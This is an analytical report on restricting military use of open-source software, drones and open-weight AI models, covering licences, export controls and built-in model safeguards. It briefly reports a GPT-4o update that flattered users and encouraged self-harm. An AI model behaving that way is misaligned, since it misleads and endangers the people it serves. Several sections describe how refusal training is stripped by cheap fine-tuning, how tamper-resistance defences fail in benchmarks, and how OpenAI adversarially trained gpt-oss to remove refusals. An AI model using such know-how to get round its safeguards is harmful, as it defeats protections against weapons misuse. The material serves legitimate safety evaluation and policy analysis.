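The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* disputes the common description of Llama as open source. The initiative maintains the standard definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to exclude any person, group or field of work. Meta's ban on military use breaks that rule, as would a ban on use in oil drilling or abortion clinics.

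The rule has a practical purpose as well as the principle that users should decide for themselves. A modern program may contain hundreds of open-source components. If every developer could forbid the uses they disliked, a company would have to check hundreds of lists before shipping a product, and some combinations of components would be unusable for almost anything. The rule avoids this, but it also means that developers who release open-source software give up any legal right to keep it out of weapons.

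ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot for drones, boats and other vehicles. It can stabilise an aircraft and fly it along a planned route. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, started the project in 2007 with an autopilot made from a Lego robotics kit, according to Scroll.media's *Spider’s Web*. Hobbyists and professionals around the world have developed it since.

404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in its attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Russian truck drivers brought the drones to within 5–10 km of the bases without knowing what they were carrying. The container roofs then opened by remote control and 117 drones flew out, according to Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS). Ukraine reported that it had destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft, but American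 officials estimated about half that number.

The evidence for ArduPilot's part comes mainly from the attack videos. It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* takes them as clear proof that the operators used ArduPilot to set routes and navigate. How much the attack depended on it is less clear. Ukraine could have used other autopilots, and smuggling the drones across Russia was surely harder. But ArduPilot was free, well tested and easy to modify, and nobody had to tell a supplier what it was for.

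Anderson wrote under footage of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." The project's code of conduct asks its developers not to knowingly support arming vehicles that run ArduPilot. Like the robot makers' pledge, this limits what the developers do, but it can't stop anyone from downloading the code.

An overwhelming majority of the smaller attack drones on both sides rely on other open-source programs, such as Betaflight and ExpressLRS, according to a master sergeant in the Swedish armed forces writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. Betaflight configures the flight controller, which runs the motors and can trigger the release of a payload. ExpressLRS handles the radio link to the pilot.

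In 2024, a Russian group that had started out collecting donations for soldiers began to modify ExpressLRS. The standard version lets pilots choose only radio frequencies that peacetime rules allow. The group removed that limit and made the radio link harder for Ukrainian forces to take over. Ukrainian forces had been sending false commands that switched off a drone's motors in the air, so the group disabled the command. This also stopped the drone's own pilot from switching the motors off, and some people were hurt.

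The group released about ten versions in a year, apparently basing the changes on reports from the front. The Swedish author counts at least 25 modified builds from Russian developers. The programmers behind the 1001 firmware had to break DJI's locks before they could do similar work on a Mavic. Developers who start from Betaflight or ExpressLRS can read and change the source code, so they can delete any restriction written into it.

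YOLOv8, the free vision model that Ukrainian developers have used to guide drones in the last part of an attack, also has an open-source licence. Its developer, Ultralytics, lets anyone use it for any purpose, but with an unusual condition: people who distribute a product containing the model must share their own source code with the product's users, unless they buy a commercial licence. An arms maker that wants to keep its guidance code secret legally therefore needs a commercial licence, which Ultralytics could refuse to sell. A wartime workshop is unlikely to share its code or buy a licence.

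Joseph Redmon, who created the first YOLO models, gave up computer-vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. Other developers continued to work on YOLO, and Ultralytics released YOLOv8 in 2023.

### Responsible-AI licences

Some developers give free access to their work but forbid certain uses through responsible-AI licences, or RAIL. DeepSeek's 2023 licence is one of these, and much of its wording matches the 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The earlier licence forbade uses such as harming children and spreading false information but did not mention armies, so DeepSeek seems to have added its military ban on purpose.

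These licences require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions too. Suppose a company fine-tunes a DeepSeek model covered by the 2023 terms and gives it to a university, which passes it to an arms maker. Both the company and the university must include the military ban in their own terms. If the university leaves it out, DeepSeek has a claim against the university as well as the arms maker, but it still has to find out what happened after two transfers it took no part in.

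DeepSeek also reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise". That right would matter for a hosted model, but not for weights on an army's own computer.

Authors sometimes attach such restrictions to ordinary software, with confusing results. Users of ccBT, a small file-sharing project, must comply with both the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, and a RAIL licence. According to the project's summary, the GPL allows use for any purpose, but the RAIL licence prohibits military use. The GPL also forbids distributors from adding restrictions, so a court would have to work out which licence the author meant.

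No reported court decision appears to have enforced a responsible-AI licence against a military user. The closest example of enforcement concerns copying. Soon after Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, somebody leaked the weights. Meta sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, the code-hosting site, which removed a tool for downloading them, but the leaked files continued to circulate. Meta was acting against people who distributed the model without permission, regardless of their purpose. A host can check for unauthorised distribution much more easily than for military use.

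### What such terms can still do

The case for keeping these restrictions is that some people obey them. A large company has lawyers who read licences, and customers and investors who may ask whether it has the right to use the software in its products. Meta's announcement of November 2024 is fairly good evidence of this, because Lockheed Martin and the other 13 companies would not have needed Meta's permission if they had been willing to ignore the military ban.

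A restriction can also help the developer get hosting sites to remove models that violate it. If someone uploads a version of Llama fine-tuned for choosing bombing targets, for example, Meta can cite its terms in a removal request. Removal makes the model harder to find, especially for small groups without the skill to fine-tune one themselves. But an army does not need to put its models on a public site.

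The companies most likely to obey a military ban are mostly in countries with working courts, so the ban restricts those countries' armies more than their rivals' armies. A developer that objects to all military work may accept this. Meta clearly did not, and its exception makes sense for a company that wants to supply one side. But even a company that does not want to choose sides may later find the right to refuse useful, for instance if a law-abiding arms maker wants to use the company's model for something the company considers indefensible. Meta kept that right with Llama 4 but gave it up with Muse Glimmer.

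## Safeguards built into open-weight models, and the case for withholding weights

An army can ignore Meta's licence terms, but it still has to work with the model Meta trained. A developer can therefore try to build restrictions into an open-weight model before publishing it, hoping they will survive in every copy. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, train it to resist later fine-tuning, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. A developer that trusts none of these methods can withhold the weights.

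### Training a model to refuse

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, some of which show it refusing harmful requests. This later training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the chemistry in its weights.

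This matters less for a hosted model, because the provider can add other checks and users normally can't change the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and a small amount of training can remove the refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that undid a commercial model's safety training for less than 20 cents.

Many users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August 2026 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. A company can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the company's own harmless documents.

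Refusals still stop people who lack the skill to remove them and won't look for an altered copy. They are a poor barrier to an army, because a team that is already fine-tuning a model for military work, as ChatBIT's developers did with LLaMA, can remove any refusals at the same time.

### Training a model to resist tampering

In AI research, "tampering" means changing a model's weights or internal activity in a way that gets around its safeguards. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences to make this harder. Some simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights until the attack has less effect. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever a harmful subject comes up, so the model can't produce a useful answer.

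Researchers who build these defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Any exaggeration may be unintentional. It is hard to attack your own work as inventively as a stranger would, and each team has chosen its own attacks and scoring method.

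*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of one Llama model with defences added by other researchers. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model is not much use to an attacker if tampering has badly damaged its abilities.

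All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Comparing three versions of the same Llama model shows the effect of the added defences.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Worst harmfulness score after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL, a variant of circuit breaking | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
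| TAR, which simulates attacks during training | about 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR made the model somewhat safer but much worse at other tasks. Most of the drop in its MMLU-Pro score came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Few people would download such a model when the undefended version is free.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general knowledge to roughly the level of guessing, yet attackers could still make those models comply with harmful requests. The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, where one of them, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be useful against accidental damage or a half-hearted attempt, but a determined attacker would use the full-strength attack.

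These results are limited because most of the models were small, though the team's early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models don't resist the attack any better. Under the same attack, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The scoring also rewards answers for being convincing, even if they are wrong, so a high score means the safeguard has gone, but the answer might still fail in a laboratory or on a battlefield.

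### Filtering the training data

Refusal training and tamper resistance are both meant to suppress dangerous knowledge the model has already learned. Filtering removes dangerous documents from the data before training, so there should be no such knowledge for an attacker to recover.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test. The team, mostly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full text and the others on versions with material related to biological weapons removed.

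Nobody could read that much text, so the team used an automatic filter with two stages. The first stage searched for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and approved documents that contained fewer than two of them. This took very little computation and cleared more than nine-tenths of the documents. A small language model then classified the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had not approved, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

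To measure what the models had learned, the team used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not very dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer earns 46% on the standard set of questions, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the list of options. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

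The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the defences added after pretraining, but had no effect on the protection from filtering.

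This result is much better than any in TamperBench, which did not test filtering. But 10,000 steps is not a lot. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can do that could probably continue for a week. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing power. The questions and documents they used had cost their original compilers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect, since few people have the expertise to write or recognise it.

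Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When the team included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team points out that a person who can find the right abstract may not need the model much anyway. That is fair for a single fact, but less so for someone who wants help combining fifty papers.

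Filtering seems to prevent only some kinds of harm. Other researchers who filtered out toxic language found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which a model can pick up from almost any text. They also tried training models on false information about biological weapons, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

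### OpenAI's attack on its own model

All these experiments used models too weak to be very dangerous. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the larger of the two models.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tested an open-weight model by playing an attacker who has expert staff and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its abilities. They then gave it a web browser and trained it to be as good as possible at biology that could help someone create a biological threat. Separately, they trained it to be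 as good as possible at breaking into computer systems.

The biology training made a large difference, partly because gpt-oss had stopped refusing. But the model still could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a model OpenAI hosts, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and beat o3 by one point on the other. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. The hacking training made very little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete multi-step attacks on simulated networks without hints.

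According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The comparison with o3 supports the conclusion because OpenAI had also judged o3 to be below that level, but this relies on OpenAI's judgement of its own model.

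METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would call a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds.

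METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined one, and a large state would have far more.

The test also provided some evidence about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several collections of biology text. It had not halved them for o4-mini, another of its models with similar general abilities, yet the two did about equally well on biology once their refusals were gone. Casper and colleagues cite this as a sign that the effect of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it. The result is compatible with that of O'Brien's team, which tried to remove a subject completely, whereas OpenAI left enough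 biology text for a model to learn the subject.

OpenAI deserves credit for testing the altered model, because a test of the released version alone would have recorded refusals that any serious attacker could remove. Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing an altered version before release. They had examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, including models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Their survey does not cover open-weight models released in 2026, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, and a developer may have run a test without publishing it.

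### Abilities too ordinary to remove

OpenAI's framework for severe risks covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but not conventional weapons. The company could therefore have run its test perfectly without learning whether gpt-oss would help an artillery unit. Filtering would also be much less useful for keeping a model out of conventional weapons than it was in O'Brien's experiment.

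Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous appears in a small number of specialised documents, and most users would not notice if a model lacked it. The military uses described in earlier sections depend on much more common abilities. A vision model that steers a drone into a lorry has to recognise lorries, and so does one that counts traffic or helps a car to brake. Planning a military supply route around damaged bridges takes the same skills as planning deliveries after a flood. Summarising intercepted messages is similar to summarising customer complaints. Removing these abilities would make the model useless to most of its civilian customers.

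A developer could filter more narrowly, for example by removing only pictures of tanks and missile launchers. A model trained this way might confuse a tank with a bulldozer, but an army at war has many pictures of enemy tanks and could easily fill the gap. Filtering protects against biological weapons partly because the missing data is expensive and few people can produce it. With conventional weapons, the user a developer most wants to stop is often the best source of the missing data.

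The weakness that O'Brien's team found by putting an abstract in the prompt is also more serious here. A staff officer who wants a summary of 200 reconnaissance reports will give the model all 200. A model that can read can summarize them reasonably well without any military knowledge from its training.

These are inferences from how filtering works, since O'Brien's team tested only biology. Casper and colleagues raise a similar doubt about cybersecurity, where attack and defense skills overlap so much that it's unclear whether a filter could separate them. Filtering may still be worth doing for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where the knowledge is rarer and the possible harm far greater, but it won't keep a model from being used in war.

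Refusal training struggles with harmless-looking requests, as hosted providers do. A model that refuses to choose bombing targets may still list the buildings within 500 metres of a railway junction, as it would for a town planner.

### Withholding the most capable weights

Because none of these safeguards is reliable in a copy the developer no longer controls, some people argue that developers should not release the weights of their most capable models. A developer can later reverse a decision to withhold weights, but not a decision to release them.

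A developer can withdraw a faulty version of a model it hosts, but not copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review. A company hosting a model can also run separate software that blocks dangerous requests, but anyone running a downloaded model can switch that software off. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

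One reply is that the feared disasters have not happened. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but says this is not evidence of safety. That slightly overstates the point, because the lack of such misuse is some evidence that the models released by mid-2025 were not very dangerous. But it is little evidence about the safety of models that are much better at biology or hacking.

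Withheld weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Those attackers are mostly states, so withholding may work better against a terrorist group than against a rival army's intelligence service.

Withholding weights mostly determines which militaries get the model. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, yet the Pentagon had a version running on its own systems. A foreign army has no such arrangement. Someone who wants American forces to have better AI than their rivals may consider this a good result, but a developer that wants to keep its model out of all weapons would also have to refuse its own government.

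### Releasing in stages

As a middle course, a developer can release a model to gradually larger groups and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety rather than on principle or commercial pressure. A developer might start with outside testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune it under supervision. At each stage, the developer could learn about unexpected uses while it could still respond.

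Casper and colleagues describe technical ways to add further stages. A developer could, for example, give users most of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own server, so that nobody could run the whole model without the developer's help. But the two parts would have to communicate for every piece of output, which would slow the model, and a skilled attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Nobody yet knows how difficult that would be for a large model.

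Staged release has worked well in other fields, such as drug trials, but it has two weaknesses as a way to keep models out of weapons. First, an army that wants to adapt a model in secret can wait for the final stage instead of revealing itself while the developer is watching. Second, the final stage is as irreversible as an immediate release, and an attacker may find a better way to train or equip the model a year later, long after the tests have ended.

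The developer also has to decide what counts as safe enough. OpenAI gave weight to marginal risk, the risk that gpt-oss would add to what was already available, and found that on most biology tests some other open model already scored at or near its level. Considering marginal risk is sensible for one company, but if every company considers only that, each release makes the next one look harmless. If ten releases in a row each raised the overall risk by 5%, an increase every developer considered negligible, the risk would end up about 63% higher. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They also expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's "High" level.

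Developers had hardly tried staged release for open weights, or at least had not written about it. None of the technical reports in Casper's survey mentioned it.

### Releasing openly

One argument for open release is that restrictions make AI use harder for regulators to see. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who are excluded keep using AI through unofficial tools or foreign providers with less supervision. The main evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

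The survey shows that people get around bans. But it covers office workers who want to finish a report faster, and employers' suspicions don't measure how often workers break the rules. The disputed question is whether people who lose access to a very capable model will find another that is equally dangerous, and the survey doesn't show that they will.

Gomes also argues that restricting open weights concentrates power. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the specialised chips that AI needs. Most countries therefore can't train a leading model, and if they can't download one either, they have to send their data to a foreign company and accept its terms.

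The war in Ukraine supports this argument better than the Gartner survey supports the first one. Ukrainian firms could build drone guidance from free vision models without anyone's permission, while SpaceX or Washington could limit the satellite links on Ukraine's drones. If the only good vision models had been hosted services, a foreign company or government could have switched off Ukraine's drone guidance too. But a freely available model also helps Russia, and it would help armed groups that most people would want to exclude. Open release spreads military power, and whether that is good depends on who gains from it.

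Open weights also have benefits unrelated to war. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records abroad, and people can adapt one to a language with too few speakers to interest a large company. Outsiders can also examine open models for flaws, including safety flaws. All the tampering research described above relies on models whose weights the researchers could change.

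Gomes also points out that the researchers who removed a model's safety training for less than 20 cents did it to a hosted model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Withholding weights does not help if the provider sells fine-tuning that can undo the safety training. However, the provider can inspect the training data, close the account or stop offering fine-tuning, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

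Even Gomes wants openness to come with some controls. He proposes moving them from the model to the hardware, using chips that let others verify what they are running. This is still mostly a plan, and an army with older chips could keep running models without these controls.

### How much Chinese models weaken one company's restraint

Özcan and colleagues point out that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish can be released freely by another. In 2025 the other company was often Chinese. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and in August 2025 Alibaba's Qwen was the top open model on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes.

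In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used biology tests to compare a version altered by hostile training with three Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models, but often not by much. On the SecureBio tests, it beat R1 by about three to five points. The team did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so the true gap may have been smaller. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, a well-funded attacker could have started from one of the other models with little loss of capability.

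Alibaba and DeepSeek also published less about their safeguards. In the documents that Casper and colleagues examined, Alibaba wrote one to three sentences about removing harmful training data, and DeepSeek's report on R1 did not mention it. Some Western developers disclosed little more about their methods, and a company may have used safeguards it did not describe. But users who want a model with few restrictions have had many options.

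Withholding weights can still delay access to the newest abilities. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. The share of refused users who find a substitute (s in the first section's formula) would be close to zero for an ability that only one private model has, and would rise towards one as open models caught up. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos in April 2026, so if open models are about as far behind in cybersecurity, anyone might be able to download something comparable by spring 2027. A year is long enough to fix many software flaws, so the delay could be very valuable to defenders who use it.

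Withholding an American model's weights probably makes almost no difference to the Chinese army's more routine work. Army bodies have already asked for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in their tenders, and nothing suggests that they need the latest American model to summarise documents or draft plans. It would matter much more if DeepSeek or Alibaba withheld their weights, at least to foreign users, but both companies gain customers by publishing their models.

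Withholding the largest models would also do little about drones. These models often have over a hundred billion parameters, far too many to run on a cheap guidance module. The vision models that steer Ukrainian drones are small and already freely available.

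## Export controls on drones, parts and AI models

If DJI refuses a customer or OpenAI keeps a model's weights private, other companies can still supply something similar. A government can bind every company on its territory and punish those that disobey, and export control law is one of its main tools for doing so. Governments have applied it to finished drones, drone parts and, more recently, AI models.

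### How an export control works

An export control usually combines a list of goods, a licence, a rule on end use and penalties.

The list defines goods by measurable features because a customs officer can't see what a buyer intends. Until August 2026, for example, the United States placed national security controls on drones that could fly out of their operator's sight for an hour or more. It also controlled those that could fly for at least 30 minutes and cope with gusts of 25 knots, according to the American law firm WSGR. Companies can check their products against these thresholds, but they can also design around them by making a drone that flies for 59 minutes and can't cope with gusts of 25 knots.

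Officials can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. They can also treat countries differently, so the same drone might need a licence for export to India but not to Canada.

The end-use rule usually depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. It matters most for small drones, because many fall below the thresholds on the list. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, points out that EU law defines military aircraft partly by whether someone "specially designed or modified" them for military use. Many drones don't fit that description until a soldier attaches explosives, often just before the flight and long after the drone has crossed the border.

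Governments back these rules with penalties. In the United States, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Since September 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control rules in a way that might endanger the security of Chinese industry or technology. The ban has no maximum length, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's weekly trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). By comparison, DJI's main threat against a dishonest dealer is to stop supplying it.

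Governments also see trade that a developer can't. DJI knows its own sales, but a customs service receives declarations from all exporters, including DJI's rivals. Officials still depend on companies for much of what they know. The exporter tells them who the buyer is. The manufacturer may be the only one who knows which distributor received a particular batch, and the distributor may be the only one who knows where it went next.

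A government can raise the share of military buyers refused (r in the first section's formula) across a whole national industry. It has much less power over the share who find another route (s) when that route starts in another country.

### China's drone controls, 2023 to 2026

China's export rules matter more for small drones than any other country's, because the Chinese company DJI alone has about 80% of the world's consumer drone market, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*.

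China had controlled some drone exports for about two decades before it announced much wider limits in summer 2023. From 1 September, exporters needed permission to ship certain drone engines, lasers, cameras, and radar and communications equipment, as well as some consumer drones, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. CSIS describes the limits as covering long-range drones that weigh more than 7 kg. The DJI Mavic, which both armies in Ukraine used for scouting, weighs about 1 kg, so a 7 kg threshold would not cover it.

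The Chinese commerce ministry added that nobody could export any other civilian drone for military purposes, so China had an end-use rule from the start, at least on paper. The ministry said the controls were not aimed at any particular country, and DJI promised to cooperate.

In changes that took effect on 1 September 2024, China lifted some temporary limits on civilian drones and added several kinds of equipment to its control list, including infrared cameras, lasers for marking targets, and high-precision inertial sensors, which help a drone track its own movement. It also banned the export of all unlisted civilian drones that could serve military purposes or terrorism, according to Fortune. In practice, this ban must depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's purpose. Soldiers can scout with nearly any flying camera, so a literal reading would ban almost every drone, yet Chinese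 companies continued to sell drones all over the world.

That leaves the same gap as DJI's ban on customers who "clearly plan" a military use. The ministry's ban also largely repeated one from a year earlier, which suggests that the 2023 version had not worked very well.

New Chinese customs rules, in force since 30 June 2026, require drone exporters to declare whether their goods are under export control, give the relevant control code, name the foreign recipient in full, and attach contracts and technical documents. These details come from Jp¥online's *China Tightens Export Declarations on Machine Tools and Drones From June 30* (2026), a translation of a summary by Japan's trade promotion agency. MLex's *China customs administration issues drone-export declaration requirements* (2026) adds that the rules also cover products that merely resemble controlled ones.

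Online sellers who ship small parcels face the biggest change. Until June they could describe their goods with a four-digit customs code, which identifies only a broad class such as unmanned aircraft. They now have to use the full ten digits, which separate goods by features such as weight. The rule seems well suited to policing the kind of trade run by the small middlemen who supplied Russia early in the war. But if the form truthfully names a trading company in Kazakhstan or Poland, customs officers still won't know who buys the drones next.

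### Whether supply to Russia and Ukraine fell equally

China's export rules apply to both the Russian and Ukrainian armies, as DJI's own sales halt did. CSIS argues that in practice the rules have helped Russia. Its main evidence is that China shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia in 2023 but only $200,000 worth to Ukraine.

These numbers are best read as describing a trade that was already very unequal before China set out to restrict it. They don't measure the effect of the controls. The Russian figure is identical to the one Defense News, citing the New York Times, gave for the first half of 2023. If both come from the same source, the data end before even the 2023 controls took effect. At the latest, they end in December 2023, nine months before the wider ban.

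They also cover only direct shipments, so they miss what Ukraine bought through European intermediaries and what Russia bought through countries such as Kazakhstan. To tell whether supply fell equally, someone would have to estimate how much reached each army, by all routes, before and after September 2024.

The evidence is indirect, but Ukraine's large orders of finished drones in 2026 suggest that it did not lose access to them. The controls do seem to have made parts harder to buy. CSIS cites reports that the prices of some components tripled for Ukrainian manufacturers, who had to buy through European middlemen and could not always get what they needed.

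Russia probably had an easier time, since it has a long border and good relations with China. CSIS also reports that China allowed Russia to set up a factory for long-range drones in Xinjiang, which Beijing denies. The controls seem to have raised Ukraine's costs more than Russia's, but this conclusion rests more on prices, geography and diplomacy than on trade data. CSIS is also not very careful here, since it repeats as fact Ukraine's claim about its share of DJI's Mavic output, which DJI denied.

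### Denying parts to American drone makers

In October 2024 China stopped the sale of batteries to Skydio, the largest American maker of commercial drones, because Skydio had sold drones to Taiwan. This was a sanction to punish one company, not an ordinary export control. The batteries had not crossed a technical threshold, and Skydio could not get them by giving more details about its customers.

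Skydio had to ration batteries until spring 2025, according to CSIS, and this reduced the supply of American drones available to Ukraine. The sanction therefore caused about half a year of disruption, including for people who had nothing to do with Taiwan. It did not put Skydio out of business, but it was effective for a measure aimed at such a cheap part, because a drone maker can't ship a drone without a battery and can't quickly design and test a replacement.

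China took similar action against more companies in June 2026, when it added ten American organisations, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, to its export control list (Thomson Reuters, *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026).

On 5 August 2026 China's commerce ministry tightened export controls for the whole American market. Chinese exporters who want to send listed drones, key parts or related technology to the United States now face a strict review of each shipment and can't use simplified licensing procedures. The ministry said it was protecting national security and meeting international duties such as non-proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026).

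The timing suggests that China was also retaliating against American restrictions. On the same day, it banned dealings with six American organisations that it accused of helping US sanctions over Xinjiang, and with a laboratory that had helped the Federal Communications Commission restrict Chinese products. *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the drone rule as one of several responses to American restrictions. It also says that suppliers will face closer checks on end users and possible military use. China may have had both motives, but if it mainly wanted to keep its parts out of weapons, it is odd that it singled out the United States and not the two countries using the most armed drones.

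The August rule restricts exports without banning them. McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, expects slower deliveries more than shortages, with small manufacturers suffering most because they have fewer alternative suppliers. She also expects American companies to buy more from countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If they do, China will lose some of its leverage each time it uses these controls, because a company with a second battery supplier is much harder to threaten.

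### Western parts in Russian drones

Western governments, unlike China's, want to keep their companies' parts out of Russian weapons. Thirty-nine countries have formed a coalition to coordinate their export controls, but the parts still reach Russia.

The best evidence comes from the wreckage of missiles and drones in Ukraine. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, photograph the remains, record the markings on each component, and ask manufacturers and governments where it went. Between February 2022 and April 2025 they sent more than 1,500 such requests. They have documented well over 12,000 components in all. The organisation wrote the first half of the study to which Hayes contributed, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies published in September 2025.

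Conflict Armament Research analysed 3,211 of the components from Russian weapons.

| Origin of component | Russian drones | Russian missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| Russian | 7.4% | 36.2% |
| Unknown | 24.9% | 11.2% |

Excluding components of unknown origin, about 90% of the drone components were foreign, compared with 59% of the missile components. The share was even higher for the Shahed 136, a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now makes in large numbers. Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 components from 20 of these drones, and all but 15 were foreign.

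About a third of the components that investigators found in Russian missiles and drones carried the brands of American-owned companies. The brand doesn't show where a part was made, because many companies design their chips but have them made elsewhere, and some of the parts were counterfeit. Investigators also see only the wreckage they can reach, which may be badly damaged, so the figure describes their sample and not the whole Russian arsenal.

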